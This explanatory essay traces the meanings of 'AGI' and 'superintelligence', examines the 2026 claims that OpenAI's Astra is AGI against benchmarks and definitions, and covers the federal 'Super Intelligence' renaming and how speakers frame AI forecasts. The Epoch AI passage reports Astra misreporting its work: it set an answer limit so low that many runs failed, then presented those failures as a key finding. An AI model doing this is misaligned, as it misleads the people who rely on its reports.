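# How AGI and superintelligence are presented in public talks, and whether belief in them works like a religion

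## What do "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. Superintelligence, which some writers call artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The largest AI companies say they aim to build one or both, and company heads, researchers and politicians regularly tell audiences that such machines are near or already here. Some critics reply that belief in their arrival works like a religion. People now use both terms for quite different things, so it is hard to assess either the claim or the reply without knowing what a given speaker means.

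For most of its history, AI was narrow. Each system did one kind of task, such as playing chess or turning speech into text. A general system could do many such tasks, apply what it learned in one to another, and handle problems nobody had prepared it for. The field's founders wanted general systems. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, hoped with his colleagues to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Their successors mostly settled for narrow problems, which they could solve, and sold the results. So much of the vocabulary in today's talks comes from outside the field's mainstream, from a statistician, a science-fiction novelist, a writer on arms control and a philosopher.

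### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician was I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on British codebreaking during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
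2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's argument rests mostly on his definition. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines. But the definition doesn't imply that the improvement will repeat. A machine might design better computers than any engineer and still be unable to design one better than itself. Or it might succeed once, and each further improvement might be harder than the last. Good's "better" could mean better than human designs or better than the machine doing the designing, and step 4 requires the latter. The argument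 also starts from a machine already far above us and doesn't explain how anyone would build it.

Good had sketched that missing part three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the money, and that spending a small percentage more would get them "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had.

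Good's 1962 essay also discusses what might go wrong. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, as some firms and countries are. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, which would leave people with devices "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages and writing rather uninspired music and poetry. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and guessed 1978 as the date for the whole development.

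Good's famous line about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web page of extracts, leaves out that condition, so the promise appears unconditional. The same page includes Good's claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was both hopeful and worried about such machines. The intelligence explosion takes up little of the 1965 paper. Most of it is a theory of how brains store meaning and memory, because Good believed that designers would first have to understand the brain, or thought, or both.

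### The singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, was more interested in what people could foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He called that point the Singularity. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. As part of his evidence, he reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept reaching a point beyond which they could not foresee the future.

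Vinge gave four routes to the singularity. One is a superhumanly intelligent computer. In the others, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might join a person and a computer so closely that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building an artificial one from scratch. So a singularity in his sense could arrive without AGI. It also seems possible for AGI to arrive without a singularity, if the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

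Later writers blurred the distinction between the singularity and the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses both terms for one event, a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. That definition omits Vinge's wall. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the word "singularity", predicted dates for it. It helps to keep the terms separate, using "intelligence explosion" for the hypothesized cause, machines that improve machines, and "singularity" for the supposed point after which people can no longer predict what follows.

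### Where "AGI" and "superintelligence" come from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a discussion of weapons, in the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud, who wrote on arms control. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

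The term "artificial general intelligence" drew little attention at first. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines that think broadly, and Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term. A small group of outsiders adopted it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser quotes Goertzel as saying that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase". The group cared most about generality and fully expected machines to surpass humans, whose level Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

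The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea to a wide public, similarly defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so even a very strong chess program doesn't qualify.

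Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now, like a vastly larger and better firm or scientific community. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

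Vinge had already drawn part of this distinction. He called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog experience, would ever arrive at one human insight. In a talk, a speaker may argue that superintelligence is coming because thousands of copies of a model will soon work in parallel around the clock. That is a reason to expect the speed and collective forms, but nobody has settled whether enough speed and enough copies would also produce the quality form.

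### From AGI to superintelligence

Speakers often move from AGI to superintelligence in a single sentence, skipping the argument that connects them. Chalmers's 2010 article *The Singularity* sets out that argument, using "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one above human level, and "AI++" for superintelligence. Its premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build these machines.

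The step from AI to AI+, which is AI beyond human level, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. Such a method produces intelligent systems, and people can easily improve the method so that it produces more intelligent ones. If developers reach human level this way, they can go further by improving the same method. Chalmers points out that human reproduction isn't extendible, because it reliably produces human-level intelligence but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent people.

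LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, an entry on a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for many years, argues that the way people build AI is extendible because all known software seems improvable. That reason is weak, since software that can be improved can't necessarily be improved very far. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, provide better evidence. They learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and developers have repeatedly made them more capable by adding computing power and data. Nothing about that method suggests that progress would stop at the human level, but the conclusion that it will continue is still an inference from past improvement to a range nobody has tested.

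The move from AI+ to AI++ requires more, because the machines now do the designing and each gain in intelligence has to bring a comparable gain in the ability to produce the next one. (Good's lizard essay contains both moves, since people extend their own method from the baby to the baby Newton before handing over the design work.) The philosopher David Thorstad questions this second move in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He breaks the hypothesis into a quantity (he considers the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He mostly doubts the acceleration, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and a single slow stage, such as a year-long experiment, can hold up everything that depends on it.

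Thorstad's objections count against an intelligence explosion, but much less against AGI itself or a superintelligence that people reach slowly. Someone can consistently expect AGI and superintelligence while rejecting the explosion, even if a speaker presents all three together.

### What the words run together

"AGI" also combines properties that don't always occur together. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can attempt, and skill is how well it does them. Musser treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Autonomy is how long and how freely a system can act without a person directing it. Economic effect is how work and output change when people use the system, which depends on prices, laws and firms' habits as well as on the system itself. Consciousness is whether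 the system has any experience at all, and neither Gubrud nor Bostrom required it. Some definitions include several of these properties. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had breadth, since it could draft a contract, write a program, explain a proof and translate a poem without retraining. Its skill was uneven. It passed a simulated bar exam but made mistakes in long multiplication. It also had little autonomy. It answered when a user typed and then stopped, and when hobbyists ran it in loops so that it could pursue goals alone, it mostly got stuck repeating the same steps. Many people used it, but economists could not find its effect in national productivity figures that year. There was no agreed test for whether it was conscious.

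In a 2023 essay that Musser recalls, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, comparable to an unskilled person. The two groups were looking at much the same behaviour but disagreed about how skilled a system with broad abilities must be to count as AGI, a question of definition that no experiment on GPT-4 could have settled.

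Agüera y Arcas defends putting breadth first by suggesting that language is "AGI-complete". Predicting the next word well, he argues, requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Musser objects that language in people is a distinct faculty, since some patients lose their speech to brain damage but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, withholds the term for a different reason. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. This standard concerns how a machine acquires its abilities, so a system that could do every job in an office could still fail to meet it.

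### How the meanings have drifted

Researchers used to redefine the boundary between machine and human intelligence whenever a machine reached it. Musser writes that they did this after programs beat people at chess and then at Go, to keep machines and humans apart. The leading companies now try to collapse that boundary. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. One person's experience with his own work is weak evidence about the model's limits, for example in mathematics. But Goertzel's complaint distinguishes speed from creativity, and the pioneers' original use of "general" didn't specify whether AGI required either.

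Meanwhile, other people have set a higher standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas says that many who now use the term mean what he would call ASI, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Two speakers who disagree about whether a system is AGI may well agree about everything it can do.

"Superintelligence" is now sometimes used for more modest systems than it once was. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals. That November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits, serve people and often concentrate on one domain, such as medical diagnosis. By Bostrom's definition, a system that is superhuman at diagnosis but can do nothing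 else is narrow AI. The older sense also survives, even within Meta. In a Newsweek report, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes a recent warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

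The US government uses the word most broadly, as a name for AI in general. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and the legal definition of AI is unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

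The order uses that legal definition for the new term. US law defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that suggest films both qualify. The federal definition requires no breadth or particular skill, unlike Bostrom's, which required a system to outdo humans in virtually every domain. A federal web page that announces a new use of Super Intelligence is therefore no evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence.

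Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him proposed legislation with a definition of Super Intelligence. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), by Inside the Suits on a website that follows up public statements, puts the deadline at 28 November. No public report of a finished draft had appeared by 6 December, when Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain what the order meant. Kratsios may still have delivered one, since the order has him send it to the president rather than the press.

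Agencies have made the change unevenly. Inside the Suits found that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site's title was "SI.gov" and "AI" no longer appeared on the page. White House staff also applied the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies". In December, Giella found a State Department page that called an initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down.

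The double meaning causes practical problems for legislators. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They used the term in roughly Bostrom's sense, but in the vocabulary that federal agencies now use, a ban on super intelligence would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to, or have reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already ordered state agencies on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order, to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

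## How could anyone tell that AGI has arrived?

To check whether a machine is AGI, whatever its makers or a government call it, one needs an operational definition, which specifies what measurement would show that it is. Researchers have proposed dozens of these definitions since 1950. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry announced that AGI had arrived, and other people tried to check the announcement against those definitions.

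### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked if this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more a matter of the company's mission and spirit, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

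Brockman had been vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between the previous model and the next one. The company had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but he said "it hasn't played out like that at all". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the "AGI era" line as a historical claim, like dating the start of the smartphone era, rather than a measurement. That seems right, and it means nobody can check the claim yet, because an era can begin with a product that falls well short of what comes later.

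Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind it. But *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (Kahn, 2026) had reported him making the same claim in March, and if he was right then, Astra can't have brought AGI in September. His evidence in March, according to TechSpot, was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

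Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had indeed defined nothing, but there was plenty of evidence about Astra. Whether it shows that AGI has arrived depends on how one defines AGI.

### Passing for a person

The oldest test is Alan Turing's, from 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to answer.

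Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test in 2025. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they believed was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of conversations when it was told to play a rather shy young person who knew internet culture. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36%.

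A few lines telling GPT-4.5 what character to play doubled its score on the Turing test, though they hardly changed its intelligence. The test measures whether a machine can seem human in a short chat. GPT-4.5 could do that but could not hold down an office job, and the result persuaded few people that AGI had arrived. The test can also miss a far more capable machine, which would lose every round if it did not pretend to be human.

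### Doing the work and earning the money

OpenAI's charter uses the standard of "most economically valuable work" but doesn't define it precisely enough to measure. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Work that machines do cheaply also tends to lose its market value, so what counts as economically valuable changes as the machines improve. The charter also doesn't specify a required success rate, which can greatly affect the result. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it is 80%.

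OpenAI has a test close to its own definition of AGI. In GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The company reported no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out.

The closest outside evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would an employee's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key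 finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard.

These results come from one small employer, whose work requires an unusual amount of judgement. The set of tasks is also biased, because tasks that AI masters are dropped. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. A low score on the remaining tasks is therefore weaker evidence about the whole job than it seems.

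Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under the companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end at AGI, and Microsoft didn't want OpenAI to declare it early. Profit is a very odd test of intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, while a machine that could do every job might earn little if a competitor gave away an equally good one.

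Later contracts first changed the procedure and then dropped it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Microsoft from the AGI clause, so the agreement runs through 2032 whatever happens, as Stratechery reported. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, his statement had no contractual consequences and no panel had to examine it, though this is no evidence that he was insincere. The panel was the only arrangement that would have required people outside OpenAI to settle on a definition of AGI and rule on whether it had been reached.

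### Grading breadth and depth

Instead of asking for a yes or a no, the Google DeepMind researchers who classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI used a grid. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues, among them Shane Legg, published it in 2023 as *Levels of AGI*. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance:

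- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- *Expert*: at least the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso*: at least the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is compared with translators, not with the whole population. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman and narrow. The grid removes much of the disagreement over GPT-4, because both sides can place it in the same square. But a system's level depends on the list of tasks, which the group left for others to draw up. Astra would be far above the median at research mathematics but, going by Epoch's experience, below it at running an experiment.

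*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing a century of test results to see which scores rise and fall together. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and an AI that scores 100% is AGI.

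GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, which in a person would suggest severe amnesia.

The total is easy to misread because the scores are added, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores, as one does for a geometric mean, GPT-5's zero in one ability would have brought its total to zero. The choice affects only partial scores, since 100% requires full marks in every ability either way. The definition is therefore fairly clear about what would count as AGI, but much less clear about how far a system scoring 57% is from it. The last few points could take a month or twenty years. Abilities that occur together in human brains may also be separate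 in machines.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference and journal, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins by noting that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

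Astra's scores on current benchmarks varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. Its lowest score was 41.4%, on AutomationBench.

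For two older tests, Turing's test and the Lovelace test, the society had only results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The society's list also includes several tests that hardly suit a language model. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. In the robot student test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines would have to qualify for the jobs that people do. More recently, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

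It also raised the question of which system was being judged. In the same week, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. A company's models may together be able to do things that no single one of them can.

The most informative entry is ARC-AGI-3, because an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran the test and ordinary people had also taken it. The foundation builds small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", so the foundation records both whether a player succeeds and how many actions the player needs.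 About 500 members of the public provided the baseline.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. A harness is the software that sends the model the state of the game and collects each move. The standard one is identical for every company's models, and with it Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and never below 96.7% with the adapter. So Astra was able to work out nearly all of the games, and its lower scores with the standard harness came mostly from losing its earlier reasoning between moves.

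OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score, from the run with the adapter. That score is arguably fair for comparing Astra with people, since the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The 37-point gap between the two scores shows that a benchmark tests a model together with the software around it, so a claim that "the model" passed is incomplete.

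ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on the basis of either score. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect result would not prove a system was AGI. The test's games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

### One system, four verdicts

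Here is how Astra fares under four of the definitions.

| Definition | What it measures | Evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Whether judges take it for a person | None published for Astra, but the older GPT-4.5 passed | Almost certainly, if passing counts |
| *Levels of AGI* | Range of tasks, and rank among skilled adults | Very wide range, with high but uneven scores | Yes, at least "emerging"; nobody has fixed the exact level |
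| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | No GDPval result; 65% of requirements met in the tests by Hong and colleagues | Not on this evidence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No published score; GPT-5 had 57%, with zero for storing memories | Unscored; no, if that zero remains |

Brockman and Marcus could accept everything in the third column and still disagree about the fourth, as the two camps did over GPT-4.

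Part of the argument over Astra is about the machine itself, specifically its memory. Under the Hendrycks definition, a system that scores zero for storing long-term memories can score at most 90% overall. Losing track between moves accounts for most of the points Astra missed on ARC-AGI-3. Developers get around the problem by having models write notes and reread them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" that hide a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memories sit inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. Researchers could test who is right by giving a model with a scratchpad the same job for six months and seeing whether it improves as a new employee would.

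Definitions chosen by individual users give answers between yes and no. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He concluded in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition, because it still fell well behind people at parts of many tasks.

### Who is moving the threshold?

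Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Critics say the companies lower it to match whatever they have just built. Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester). The complaint has some merit. OpenAI's charter sets a demanding definition of AGI, but at the launch of Astra the company's president left the question to users. Huang has given two different grounds for his claim in six months, and he sells AI chips. His financial interest is a reason to check it, but doesn't make the claim false.

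Sceptics face an older complaint, known as the AI effect, that people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised a quip by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Forrester makes a version of this complaint against Marcus. Marcus co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, yet in September he judged Astra by the ten tasks he had set with Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. They include a Nobel-calibre discovery and an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could manage. In his defence, he and Brundage published the list in December 2024, long before Astra, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to it, though he did choose the harder of two existing tests.

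Raising the standard is sometimes correct. Many people once assumed that playing chess at grandmaster level required general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing except play chess. This showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so people were right to drop it even though Deep Blue had passed.

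If every passed test is treated this way, no result could ever show that AGI has arrived. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that people would keep needing fewer actions than AI, and after Astra it reported that they hadn't. It is now planning harder tests. This differs from the AI effect because François Chollet, who created the series, has named a stopping point. He says AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That condition is demanding, but a machine could conceivably meet it.

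Huxiu argues that if Astra were really AGI, the dispute would be over, so the dispute itself shows that it isn't. This argument fails because people can agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### Should AGI be a goal at all?

Some researchers would rather stop looking for a threshold. In a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that the goal does harm whether or not anyone reaches it. They say the shared term makes people who want different things appear to agree, and encourages bad science because a hypothesis about something undefined is hard to refute. In their view, the goal also makes the choice of what to build look purely technical when it is partly political, and keeps most of the people affected out of that choice. They argue that researchers adopt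 the goal more because of funding and fashion than merit, and that the promise of a general system lets researchers put off awkward questions about what it is for and who will be accountable for it. They recommend that researchers pursue many different, specific goals.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same complaint about vagueness but draw the opposite conclusion, that someone should define AGI properly and measure it. This is a good answer to the charge of bad science. Their score of zero for memory is specific and checkable, and researchers with only narrow goals probably would not have found it, because no narrow task requires a list of everything an educated adult can do.

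Followers of I. J. Good would say the best defence of AGI as a goal is that aiming at generality has worked. For decades researchers built separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions, and then general language models overtook most of them. The 2026 proofs in mathematics also came from such models. This is strong evidence for general methods but weaker evidence for AGI as a target, because a laboratory can train a general model and still judge it by whether it translates contracts or finds tumours. It also doesn't answer the political objection, because a better test of whether a machine can do most people's work has no bearing on whether anyone should build one or who gets to decide.

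## How do speakers tell an audience that it is near?

People who give talks about AGI rarely stop to choose one of these definitions. They have twenty minutes and a mixed audience, so they tend to give a vivid prediction and move on. A listener who wants to check the prediction later needs five things from it:

- *Event*: what will happen.
- *Threshold*: how much of it has to happen to count.
- *Date*: by when.
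- *Probability*: how likely the speaker thinks it is.
- *Judge*: who decides whether it happened, and by what rule.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have would exist by the end of the decade. His forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, and "all" sets a threshold, though a very demanding one. He didn't say who would judge the result, so in 2030 he and a critic could still disagree about whether some system has a physicist's creativity. Few public statements about AGI are this complete, and most leave out more in a few recurring ways.

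### A near date for an undefined event

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). The date makes this sound like a forecast, but it is hard to think of an outcome that would prove him wrong. Pocket calculators already do things that people cannot, and if he meant something more ambitious, the mathematical proofs of 2026 arguably made him right four years early.

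Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive "within three to five years". According to Fortune (2025), by August he was using the New York Times to urge Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still think the obsession with it is unhealthy. But Schmidt had never specified what he expected, so nobody could tell whether he had changed his estimate or only his emphasis.

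Some speakers give a date for a threshold that isn't well defined. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that an AI 10,000 times smarter than people would exist within ten years. "10,000 times" has no meaning here because intelligence has no unit of measurement. IQ scores rank people against each other, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2031. The meaning of his prediction depends on which tasks he has in mind, since Deep Blue was already smarter than any human at chess.

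Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term "AGI" and described "powerful AI" instead. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at many times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. People may disagree with his criteria, but an outsider could check whether a system meets each one.

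In ordinary conversation, people can be vague about what they predict and when it will happen. When a parent says her son will speak good French by next summer, nobody asks her what counts as good. Precision matters more when listeners will act on the date, for example by choosing a degree or writing a budget.
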